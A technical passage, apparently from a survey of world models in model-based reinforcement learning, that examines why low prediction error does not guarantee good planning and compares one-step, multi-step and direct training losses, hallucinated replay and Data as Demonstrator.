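|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6, 7, 8 | 25 | 25 | 0 | first plan (best) |
| Model B | 2.2, 1, 3 | 0.81 | 0.004 | 0.81 | second plan |
| Model C | −4, −3, −2 | 25 | 25 | 0 | third plan (worst) |

Model A's squared error is about 30 times model B's, yet A leads to the best plan and B does not. A's predictions are all too high by 5, so they still rank the plans correctly. B's errors are small but vary from plan to plan, which reverses the order of the first two.

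The two parts in the table come from an exact split. Write $e_k$ for the error in the predicted outcome of plan $k$, and $\bar e$ for the average error over all $K$ plans. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_k\|e_k\|^2=\|\bar e\|^2+\frac1K\sum_k\|e_k-\bar e\|^2$$

The first term is the error that all the plans share, and the second is the plan-specific error. There is no cross term because the deviations $e_k-\bar e$ add up to zero.

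Model C shows that an error shared by all predictions can also do harm. Shifting every prediction by the same amount affects the ranking just as shifting the goal by that amount in the opposite direction would. Model A in effect moves the goal to −5, and the first plan is still the nearest. Model C moves it to 5, past all three outcomes, so the order reverses. In this example, the planner chooses correctly for any prediction shift above −1.5.

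When outcomes have several dimensions, the direction of the shift matters as well. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, show that a shared error changes the difference in squared distance between plans $i$ and $j$ by

$$2\,\bar e\cdot(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)$$

where $\hat s_i$ and $\hat s_j$ are the predicted outcomes. If a model places everything too far to the left but the plans differ only in height, this is zero. The squared error still counts the shift in full.

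Plan-specific errors are also harmless if they are small compared with the differences in cost between plans. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves such a condition for disturbances to the camera image. The planner's choice stays the same if the cost gap between the best plan and each alternative is larger than the most the disturbance can change those two plans' costs in total.

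An error shared by all the candidate plans is more dangerous near a threshold such as cartpole's angle limit. If the model underestimates every angle, all the plans may seem to stay within the limit, and the planner cannot tell them apart.

### The same error in different variables

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters which variables a model predicts wrongly, in a small world where they knew which variables affect the task. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which include a colour and the positions of two distractor objects, have no effect on it.

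The experiment used 48 models made by adding noise to the true dynamics, with eight noise levels for the relevant variables and six for the irrelevant ones. It also used seven trained neural networks. With the noisy models, the planner tried all 256 sequences of four actions and looked up the exact value of each predicted final state.

Across the 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always came with more success and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. For error on the relevant variables alone, the correlation was −0.84. Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but one reached the goal in 97% of episodes and the other in 37%.

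The correlations depend heavily on the experiment's design. The planner doesn't use the irrelevant variables, so errors in them can't affect its decisions. Noise on those variables raises total error by up to 1.84, while noise on the relevant ones raises it by at most 0.12, so total error mostly reflects irrelevant noise. At any fixed level of irrelevant noise, the model with lower total error always does at least as well. A narrower range of irrelevant noise would therefore have made total error look like a better guide to decision quality.

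A second task in the same world shows that a variable's relevance depends on the task as well as the variable. In this task, the colour determines which of two goals is safe, and reaching the other goal ends the episode with a penalty. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour and a model with equally strong noise on an irrelevant variable. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with the noisy colour dropped to 82%, even though its total error was slightly lower than that of the other model, which stayed at 97%.

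Across the seven trained networks, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to do better. The network with the lowest error on the relevant variables reached the goal in only 4% of episodes. Its training had left out the irrelevant variables, and its rollouts drifted away from the training data. Wang, Fan and Huang also tried to estimate from data which variables matter. Their estimates put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Error on the relevant variables is therefore a useful guide only when those variables are already known, and even then a trained network with low error on them can still fail.

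### Rare events that decide the return

Planning with another of their networks never reached the goal, although the network's average error was small for every variable. The network had learned from 12,000 random transitions, in which the agent rarely picks up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key". The simulated door opens only if this value is above 0.5, so every plan through the door failed in the simulation.

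Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, found the same kind of failure in models of Atari games. They used published models from three families to predict 60 steps of play from recorded actions. A separate detector identified rewards and episode endings in the predicted frames. Liu and Tang then replaced some of the predicted transitions with the real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared. The table gives medians over the 44 combinations of model and game on which the detector was reliable, a few of which used models they trained themselves.

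| Transitions replaced | Return error removed |
|---|---|
| Those around rewards and episode endings | 70% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number, with the largest pixel errors | 15% |

Replacing the events helped more than replacing random transitions in 39 of the 44 cases. But the frames around events had slightly lower pixel error than the rest, so training with an ordinary image loss does not focus on them. In another test, the planner ranked eight plans from each of 150 game states. Restoring the events improved the ranking in all seven cases that passed the reliability checks, while restoring random transitions barely changed it.

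Better prediction fixed much of this. Liu and Tang replaced their own simple predictor with a diffusion network, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. On the game Freeway, the share of reward events that appeared at the right step rose from 9% to 94%, and the error in the return fell by about three quarters. The same network trained on plain squared error reproduced 95% of the events, so the improvement came from the more capable network and did not require a loss that accounts for reward.

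### Which part of the error matters in image-based planning?

Recorded data contain the outcome of only one plan from each state, so they cannot be used to measure the plan-specific error. Min et al. and Lu et al. avoided this problem by resetting a simulator to the same state before carrying out each candidate plan. As in V-JEPA 2, their models predict image representations, and the planner compares these predictions with the representation of a goal image.

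Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks: pushing a block (PushT), reaching with an arm (Reacher), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). For each task, they used 256 start states, each with 300 candidate plans from the last round of the cross-entropy method.

The shared error was larger than the plan-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations. The researchers then used the real outcomes to correct each error separately, and compared the new rankings with how far each plan actually ended from the goal. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the plan-specific error improved both the ranking and the quality of the top 30 plans more than correcting the shared error did, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16.

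An earlier round with 64 start states gives an extreme example, DINO-WM on Reacher:

| Part corrected | Squared error removed | Rank correlation with real distance | Real error of the top 30 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.633 | 1.27 |
| Shared | 92% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| Plan-specific | 8% | 0.836 | 0.91 |

The comparison somewhat favours the plan-specific correction, because it uses the real outcome of each of the 300 plans, while the shared correction uses only their average. Whether the shared error dominates also depends on the candidate plans. The last round of the cross-entropy method presumably produces similar plans with similar errors. When Min and colleagues used four separately chosen plans per state, the plan-specific error was the larger part in 15 of 16 cases. In a separate test with a fifth model, LeWorldModel, they carried out the average of the 30 top-ranked plans,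 and correcting the shared error worked better on PushT and Reacher.

Their analysis also shows how squared error can lead a model to understate the differences between plans. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and real differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones. The plan-specific error, as a share of the real variation between plans, is

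$$(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2$$

With $c$ = 0.3, a model that gets the size right ($g$ = 1) has an error of 1.40, while a model that shrinks the differences to $g$ = 0.3 has an error of 0.91. So a model that cannot predict which way an action will push the block gets a lower loss by predicting that the action has little effect. On PushT, further training on squared error shrank the predicted differences from 71% to 25% of their real size at 100 steps ahead and did not clearly improve their direction.

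Min and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the training loss. They trained models with six losses on each of the four tasks, three times each, for 72 runs in total. Some losses improved the plan-specific predictions, but when they ran the planner on models from three of the six, they found no confirmed gain over ordinary squared error. On Reacher, for instance, one loss cut the plan-specific error by 8%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points. The interval for that change ran from −8.1 to +3.5, so a gain of a few points is still possible.

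Lu and colleagues studied which reductions in prediction error lead to better choices. They further trained six published models, covering two families and five tasks, with three recipes each, for 18 configurations. Prediction error on test states fell in all 18, by up to 30%, but the benefit to decisions varied widely. With DINO-WM on PushT, one recipe closed 57% of the gap between choosing by predicted outcomes and choosing by real ones. On Cube, a recipe that reduced error by a similar amount closed only 8% of the gap, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

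To explain the difference, they measured the error in the predicted costs that remains after the best possible rescaling and shift, since neither of these can change which plan looks best:

$$\inf_{a>0,\;b}\ \max_k\left|a\,\hat c_k+b-c_k\right|$$

Here $\hat c_k$ is the predicted cost of plan $k$, and $c_k$ is the cost computed from its real outcome. The real cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best plan by at most twice this residual. In the cart example, with squared distance as the cost, the real costs are 1, 4 and 9, and the residual is about 0.36 for model A, 2.7 for B and 4 for C. The best plan's real cost is 3 lower than the next plan's, which is more than twice A's residual, so the plan chosen using A is guaranteed to be the best one. For C, the bound is 8, which equals the difference in real cost between the plan chosen using C and the best plan.

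Across the 18 configurations, the reduction in a root-mean-square version of this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices. The correlation was 0.73 for Lu and colleagues' preregistered measure, the change in how often the model orders two plans correctly. It was a moderately strong 0.61 for the reduction in squared prediction error, so making the models more accurate did tend to help. It is uncertain how much better the residual predicts improvement than squared error does. Even with 18 independent cases, a correlation of 0.61 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.84, and these 18 come from only six starting models.

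They also reduced the plan-specific error without changing the training, by combining three separately trained models:

1. Each model predicts a cost for every candidate plan.
2. The planner rescales each model's costs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the candidates.
3. It averages the three rescaled costs of each plan and adds a penalty for disagreement.
4. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

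Averaging models weakens the optimiser's curse where their errors differ. The averaged models chose better plans than a single model in 12 of the 18 configurations, and better plans than a single model trained three times as long in 14 of them. In real runs on PushT with LeWorldModel, averaging raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single model given three times as many candidate plans reached 89.3%. Across the nine preregistered comparisons, however, the average gain was only half a percentage point. Models that differ only in their random seed share most of their errors. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from combining models trained with different recipes, but the difference was not statistically clear.

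Choosing better among fixed plans does not always raise the success rate either. DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of real runs after the extra training that closed 57% of the gap on PushT, compared with 91% before it. An agent that replans can often recover from a poor choice, and success rates near 90% leave little room to improve.

### When the goal measure is at fault

A planner can also choose badly because its measure of distance to the goal is poor. Min and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same plans twice, first using the model's predicted outcomes and then using the representations of the real outcomes. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the real physical error for LeWorldModel.

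| Task | Predicted outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, almost all of the ranking error comes from the predictions. On Cube, the distance between the two image representations is almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its target, so better predictions cannot fix the ranking. All five kinds of model had this problem.

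Lu and colleagues blame the goal measure less. In their tests, it was at fault in at most 20% of states for any model and task, including Cube, while prediction errors were at fault in 28% to 94%. The results may differ because Min and colleagues looked at the ranking of all 300 plans and at the top 30, while Lu and colleagues looked only at the plan with the best score. A goal measure could pick out the one plan that puts the cube on its target and still order the others almost at random.

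A model that learns its own representation can also lower its prediction error by keeping less information about the image, which makes its targets easier to predict. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's loss that prevents this, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task. Prediction errors therefore cannot be compared between models with different representations.

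### How should researchers evaluate a model?

The debate on evaluation is partly about what a model is for. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* sorts the evidence that papers offer into eight levels. The lowest is evidence that predicted video looks realistic. Higher levels include evidence that predictions match recorded futures, that they respond correctly to a change of action, and that the model ranks policies correctly. The highest is evidence that using the model improves decisions. The paper accepts realism as a proper aim for a video generator and acknowledges that it can correlate with usefulness for control, but criticizes researchers for often using lower-level evidence to support claims about decisions.

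Its survey of about forty papers on control and robot learning found that most evidence came from comparing predictions with recorded futures or measuring a policy's final success. Only about a dozen papers tested whether the model ranked policies correctly. Essentially none compared predicted and real returns for a policy optimised inside the model, which is the most direct test of whether the policy exploits the model's errors. The paper also cites WorldArena, a benchmark with sixteen measures of video quality, on which models rank differently by appearance than by usefulness.

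Final success is also an imperfect measure of a dynamics model, because it depends on the planner, the reward model and the test conditions as well. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom whose one-step errors span a sevenfold range. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was a short way ahead, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when it was further ahead. Depending on how far ahead the goal was, success ranged from 12% to 54% under one limit on the number of steps, and from 14% to 80% under another. Three versions of one model on one task cannot show how common such reversals are, but they show that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the goal was.

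Lu and colleagues prefer to compare models on a fixed set of plans with known outcomes. In a normal run, changing the model also changes which plans the planner considers and which states the agent reaches, so a higher success rate does not show that the model ranks plans better. Their approach needs a simulator that researchers can reset to the same state, and this is hard to do with a real robot. A fixed set can also miss cases where the planner exploits model errors, because the plans involved may be outside the set.

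## Does training on multi-step prediction error help?

Training a model on its prediction errors several steps ahead helps mainly when the model lacks something it needs, such as part of the state or enough capacity. If the model receives the full state and can represent the true dynamics, the ordinary one-step loss does as well or slightly better. More accurate long forecasts also do not always lead to a higher return.

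### Three ways to train for a long forecast

The one-step loss starts every prediction from a recorded state:

$$\sum_t\left\|f_\theta(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

The multi-step loss uses the same model but rolls it out during training. The rollout starts from a recorded state, $\hat s_t=s_t$, and continues with the recorded actions, $\hat s_{t+j}=f_\theta(\hat s_{t+j-1},a_{t+j-1})$. The loss adds up the errors along the way, with a weight $\alpha_j$ for the error $j$ steps ahead:

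$$\sum_t\sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\left\|\hat s_{t+j}-s_{t+j}\right\|^2$$

A direct multi-step model has a separate function $g_j$ for each number of steps. It takes the recorded state and all the actions up to that point, and it never uses its own predictions as input:

$$\sum_t\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left\|g_j(s_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+j-1})-s_{t+j}\right\|^2$$

The one-step loss is the cheapest and easiest to minimise. For a linear model, least squares gives the exact answer.

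The multi-step loss also tests the model on its own predictions, but it is harder to minimise. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that it isn't convex even for a linear model. If a system multiplies its state by 0.78 at each step, a model that multiplies by −0.78 still predicts two steps ahead perfectly, because the two minus signs cancel. A loss on the second step alone is therefore the same for this model and the correct one.

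Gradients through a long rollout also tend to vanish or explode. If the model multiplies the state by θ at each step, its 25-step prediction is proportional to θ²⁵, whose derivative is 25θ²⁴. This derivative is about 0.0000015 at θ = 0.5, 2 at θ = 0.9 and 246 at θ = 1.1.

Noise is another drawback of training on multi-step error. If a system multiplies its state by 0.9 and adds a random disturbance at every step, the state 25 steps later contains 25 disturbances, with a combined variance about five times that of a single one. Each long-range target therefore provides less information about the dynamics than a one-step target.

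The direct model has equally noisy targets and many more parameters. A linear one-step model of cartpole, with four state variables and one action, has 20 parameters. A linear direct model for 25 steps has 2,900 if every prediction can depend on every action. But the direct model doesn't take its own predictions as inputs, so its errors don't compound.

### When the model receives the full state

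Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared the three options on linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ a random action and $w$ Gaussian noise. The systems are stable, so disturbances die out. All the predictors are linear and use only the latest observation.

If that observation is the full state, all three options converge to the true dynamics as the number of data points N grows. With finite data, each has some extra error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Somalwar and colleagues prove that this error is smallest for the one-step loss, larger for the multi-step loss and largest for the direct model, although ties are possible.

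The one-step loss does best because, with Gaussian noise, least squares on single transitions is the maximum-likelihood estimate. For large N, this estimate uses all the information about $A$ and $B$ in the data. The multi-step loss fits the same parameters to noisier targets. The direct model does worse still because it doesn't use the fact that the two-step dynamics are the one-step dynamics applied twice, so it has to learn $A$, $A^2$, $A^3$ and so on separately.

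For a system with a single state variable that shrinks by a factor $a$ per step and no actions, their formulas give the following extra error, added up over predictions one and two steps ahead and multiplied by N:

| $a$ | One-step loss | Multi-step loss | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 4.24 | 4.39 | 4.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.92 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

These differences are tiny. With 1,000 data points and $a$ = 0.5, the largest gap in the table is 0.00075, while the noise causes an unavoidable error of 2.25. The direct model's disadvantage grows when the horizon is long and it must also learn the effects of actions. For example, if we add one action with as much influence as the noise to the same system and predict 25 steps ahead, again with 1,000 data points, the extra error is about 0.2% of the unavoidable error for the one-step loss and 2.7% for the direct model.

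The gap in the table disappears as $a$ approaches 1, but this doesn't hold for larger systems. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables. One always shrank by a factor of 0.75, and the other shrank by a factor of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The ordering was the same in all three cases, and the gap did not close.

### When part of the state is hidden

The order reverses if the model receives only part of the state, or a noisy measurement of it. Some of the resulting error remains even with unlimited data, and the part of it that could in principle be avoided is called the bias. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the bias is smallest for the direct model, larger for the multi-step loss and largest for the one-step loss, again with ties possible.

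With unlimited data, the direct model minimises the multi-step error over all linear predictors. Training on the multi-step loss minimises the same error, but only over predictors that apply one model repeatedly. Training on the one-step loss also produces a predictor of this kind, but it minimises a different error, so the resulting multi-step error cannot be lower than that of the model trained on the multi-step loss.

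Their example has two state variables:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{bmatrix}$$

The model receives a noisy reading of only the first variable. The hidden second variable pushes the first one up or down, rather like a velocity. The spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is 0.9, so disturbances eventually fade by roughly 10% per step. But a model trained on one-step loss learns to multiply the reading by 0.99. This is the best possible guess for a single step, because a high reading usually comes with a hidden push that keeps it high for a while. The push then fades, but a model that keeps multiplying by 0.99 doesn't account for this.

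The table shows the factor by which each model multiplies the current reading to predict a later one.

| Steps ahead | One-step model, rolled out | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

At 25 steps, the one-step model's mean squared error is 27% higher than the direct model's and 19% higher than the error from always predicting zero.

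Measurement noise alone can cause a similar problem. Suppose a system multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step, and noise makes up 5% of the variance of the readings. The best one-step factor is then 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, because part of any high reading is probably noise. A rollout applies the 0.95 correction at every step, although only the initial reading contains noise. After 25 steps, it has multiplied that reading by 0.22, but the best 25-step factor is 0.74.

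In both examples, the error arises because the model has only the latest reading. A model that also received earlier readings could estimate the hidden variable and average out some of the noise, so multi-step training should have a smaller advantage for models with memory.

Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in a small nonlinear system, using 200 datasets of 300 points each and horizons of 5 to 25 steps. They left a proof for nonlinear systems to future work.

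### From better forecasts to better control

Somalwar and colleagues also used the models for model-predictive control with a quadratic cost. They prove that when the model receives the full state, the cost approaches its limit at least as fast with the one-step loss as with the multi-step loss, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

In a simulation with a 20-step horizon and 2,500 datasets, the one-step loss beat the multi-step loss. The direct model also beat the multi-step loss in control, despite predicting less accurately. Somalwar and colleagues have no theorem about the direct model's control performance, so this reversal remains unexplained. The reversal is a small case of objective mismatch that occurred without neural networks, a reward model or distribution shift from exploration.

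When part of the state was hidden, some controllers failed to stabilise the system, which makes the long-run cost infinite. In the simulated system, the hidden variable shrank by a factor of 0.75 per step. When the observed variable shrank by a factor of 0.6, the one-step loss led to an unstable controller if data were scarce. When the observed variable also shrank by a factor of 0.75, only the direct model led to a stable controller.

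One reason is that the direct model's lower bias brings its controller closer to the right one. Somalwar and colleagues also suggest that errors many steps ahead come mostly from the slowest-fading patterns in the system, which a controller must get right to keep the system stable. If so, multi-step training emphasizes the patterns that matter for control without using any information about the cost function.

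### Impossible images and hallucinated replay

Limited capacity can have the same effect as a hidden variable. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) shows this with Mini-Golf, a game on a screen of 20 × 3 black or white pixels. The agent must time its hit so that the ball knocks down a wall, bounces back and later rolls over a pit while a sliding cover is in place. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it in the last two frames. A neighbourhood 9 pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but with a width of 7 the model cannot predict whether a ball is about to bounce off the wall.

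This small flaw in the model ruins its rollouts. Eventually the model draws a stray black pixel next to the ball, which never happens in the real game. The training data contain no such image, so the predictions for nearby pixels are arbitrary and produce more stray pixels. Within a few frames, the picture no longer shows where the ball is.

Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, trains the model on such images:

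1. Pick a random moment in the recorded data.
2. Replace one of the two preceding frames with a frame sampled from the model.
3. Keep the real next frame as the target.
4. Add this pair to the ordinary training data.

The model still draws the stray pixel, but it learns that a lone black pixel should turn white again.

The planner ran 50 rollouts of up to 80 steps for each action. With a model trained only on real frames, it did no better than a random agent. With a model trained using hallucinated replay, it played almost perfectly, even though the model's one-step likelihood was no better and, in one variant, much worse. The effect is far larger than any in the linear theory, because a small error in an image can ruin the rest of the forecast.

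Even an irrelevant detail can cause the failure. Talvitie added a column of blinking lights that had no effect on the game and whose pattern the model could not learn. In rollouts, the model produced light patterns that never occur in the real game, and these errors spread to its predictions of the ball. In another variant, a digit on the screen showed the final score. The reward model learned to rely on the digit, which made sense on real frames but was useless in rollouts, where the digit was often wrong. With hallucinated replay, the reward model learned to use the ball's position instead.

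When the neighbourhood was wide enough for perfect predictions, hallucinated replay had no advantage and slowed learning slightly. It also did not help neural networks with only two hidden units, which could not learn the game under any training. It worked best for models that could capture some but not all of the dynamics.

### Why correcting errors can matter more than avoiding them

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives a theoretical reason. In its example game, a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts from a single frame, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the middle is moving. The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets the bullseyes wrong, produces images unlike any in the data, and soon predicts that whole targets disappear. Another model in the same class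 makes the same one-step errors but recovers from them, and is useful for planning.

To measure this ability, run the same actions in the environment and in the model. Call the real state $s_t$ and the simulated state $z_t$. The hallucinated error is the probability that the model, starting from its own state $z_t$, fails to predict the real next state $s_{t+1}$. For a deterministic environment with rewards between 0 and M, Talvitie proves that the error in a policy's T-step value is at most

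$$2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right]\;\le\;\frac{2M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the usual bound based on one-step error. With γ = 0.99, T = 50 and M = 1, the largest possible return is about 39, and the one-step bound is 17.7 if the model fails on 1% of real states. If the model fails on 2% of its own simulated states, the bound based on hallucinated error is 1.5.

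The result requires a policy whose actions don't depend on the state, such as a random policy or a fixed sequence of actions. If the actions depend on the state, they may differ between the two trajectories once the states differ, and then a mismatch no longer shows that the model is wrong.

Random environments cause the same difficulty, as Talvitie shows with a coin that lands once and then stays put. Suppose the real coin lands heads and a perfect model samples tails. The model then correctly predicts that tails will remain tails, but hallucinated training gives it heads as the target. A model trained on enough such pairs would learn that coins turn over after landing. Talvitie notes that any method comparing sampled rollouts with recorded ones has this problem. He therefore uses deterministic examples, in which the model's uncertainty comes from its own limitations.

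The paper builds these ideas into an algorithm that extends Ross and Bagnell's repeated data collection. The algorithm learns a separate model for each rollout step, so the model for step 10, for instance, trains on the kinds of errors that nine steps of simulation produce. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) extends the algorithm to learned rewards. It isn't obvious what reward an impossible state should have, so Talvitie's error bound accounts for the reward model's predictions in such states as well as in real ones.

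### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, developed a similar method called Data as Demonstrator. It treats long forecasts as an imitation problem, in which the recorded trajectory demonstrates how to get back on course:

1. Fit a one-step model to the recorded transitions.
2. Roll it out from the start of each recorded trajectory.
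3. Pair each predicted state $\hat s_t$ with the real next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. Add these pairs to all the data so far, refit the model and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the lowest error on validation trajectories.

Unlike the multi-step loss, the procedure treats the predicted states as fixed inputs. No gradient passes through the rollout, so each round is an ordinary one-step regression that any regression method can fit. Venkatraman and colleagues prove a guarantee much like Ross and Bagnell's. If the fitting method is a suitable online learner, some round produces a model whose error on its own predicted states is about as low as the best single model's error on the data from all the rounds.

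But that best model may be poor, because the added pairs can contradict the real data. For example, if a recorded pole falls from 0.10 to 0.12 radians in a step that the rollout starts at 0.15, the method adds a pair in which a falling pole moves from 0.15 back to 0.12. A real pole falling at 0.15 would fall further. In Mini-Golf this does little harm, because an image with stray pixels has no real successor for the added pair to contradict. In cartpole the predicted state is often physically possible, so the false pair makes the model less accurate in that state.

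The method still lowered the error in tests on linear models. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in each system's own units, of Venkatraman and colleagues' forecasts for a simulated cartpole and for two recordings of a toy car on a slot track.

| System | Steps ahead | Ordinary fit | With Data as Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 50 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| Cartpole | 300 | 222.9 | 165.4 |
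| Slot car, first recording | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.0120 |
| Slot car, first recording | 300 | 0.541 | 0.029 |
| Slot car, second recording | 50 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 |
| Slot car, second recording | 300 | 0.0087 | 0.0079 |

The gain on the first slot-car recording was large because the ordinary fit was unstable and Data as Demonstrator made it stable. The ordinary fit had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, so it could magnify an error 38 times over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, which shrinks the same error by a third over the same number of steps. Where the ordinary fit was already stable, as it presumably was for the second recording, the improvement was about a tenth or less.

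*Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems with actions and reported that the resulting models worked well for designing controllers, in simulation and on real robots.

### Direct models in reinforcement learning

A policy needs a state at every step to choose its next action, so predicting only the final state isn't enough. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, therefore learn a function for every horizon up to H. To simulate the third step, the agent predicts the state after two actions, lets the policy choose a third action from that state, and then predicts the state after all three actions from the original real state. The policy uses the intermediate predictions to choose actions, but the model never takes them as inputs.

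They bound the error in an H-step return for both kinds of model. With H = 8, the one-step model's bound is proportional to 28 times its one-step error, as in the L = 1 case of the recursion for compounding error. The direct model's bound is proportional to the sum of its errors at one to seven steps ahead, so it is smaller if those seven errors average less than four times the one-step model's error. Whether they do depends on how much harder the later states are to learn.

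Asadi and colleagues tested both models in an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function. The agent estimated the value of each action from five model rollouts of up to eight steps. On cartpole, a two-link pendulum and a lunar lander, the direct model matched or beat the one-step model over 100 runs per task. It was also more accurate at longer horizons. Training it takes H times as much computation, but the total running time was always less than double.

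The result is encouraging for short horizons and simple tasks. With eight steps and a few discrete actions, the direct model has far fewer action sequences to learn than it would for a planner that looks 25 or 50 steps ahead.

### Weighted losses and noisy measurements

In *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on the weighted multi-step loss, with gradients through the whole rollout. They compared several ways of choosing the weights $\alpha_j$ on cartpole swing-up. When they put all the weight on the second step, the model became worse at predicting the first. They also tried learning the weights during training, but nearly all the weight went to the first step, where errors are smallest.

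Weights that decay exponentially worked best. For a ten-step loss, the best decay factor was 0.3, which puts about 70% of the weight on the first step, 21% on the second and 6% on the third. Errors at later steps are larger, so they can still influence training, but the loss is much closer to a one-step loss than the name "ten-step" implies.

The models made better long forecasts. Benechehab and colleagues then trained policies inside them and measured the return on the real task, with three runs each:

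| Training data | One-step loss | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium policy | 813 | 813 | 832 | 842 |
| Expert policy | 807 | 831 | 822 | 730 |
| Expert policy, noisy | 580 | 539 | 639 | 558 |
| Random policy | 309 | 215 | 179 | 208 |

The paper interprets the table as showing that multi-step losses help on the datasets that require accurate long forecasts, though it notes that the improvement is not statistically significant. The clearest difference is on the random data, where every multi-step loss did worse than the one-step loss and the 90% intervals do not overlap. When the agent could keep collecting data, no method had a clear advantage.

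A follow-up paper, *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), covers eight datasets from cartpole, a simulated swimmer and half-cheetah. It adds measurement noise of up to 5% of each variable's range. With noise, the multi-step loss significantly improved forecasts over 50 steps on most datasets, and on most of these the benefit grew with the noise.

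A system with one variable shows how noise can favour a longer loss. Let the true state follow $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t$, and let each observation add independent noise with variance σ². Given one known starting state $s$, a one-step fit estimates θ with variance σ²/s². A two-step fit estimates θ² and takes the square root, which has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4\theta^2s^2}$$

At θ = 0.78, the two-step estimate has 41% of the variance of the one-step estimate, because the parameter has acted twice by the second observation but the measurement noise enters only once. The variance is lower only when θ is above one half, because otherwise the signal fades too quickly. At θ = 0.3, the two-step variance is almost three times the one-step variance. The two-step estimate can also be biased, so an equal mix of the one-step and two-step losses worked best in simulation.

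This is consistent with the result that one-step training is best in noisy linear systems, because the noise there disturbs the system itself. Those disturbances accumulate over the steps and make distant targets less informative. Measurement noise doesn't change the system's path, so a distant observation is no noisier than a near one.

Better forecasts again brought little or no improvement in control. On one cartpole dataset without noise, Benechehab and colleagues found that two-step and four-step losses raised the return only marginally. A ten-step loss did not raise it, even when they chose its weights to maximise the return. With 1% noise, all returns dropped a lot, and no multi-step loss improved on the one-step loss. They tested returns only on this dataset, so the failure may not be general. They suggest objective mismatch and the difficulty of optimising long rollouts as possible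 causes.

Other groups' results on the best horizon are mixed. According to Benechehab and colleagues, two earlier studies, which weighted the error at each step equally, found that only short horizons of two to five steps helped, while a third used ten steps successfully for model-predictive control.

### Stable training on a real robot

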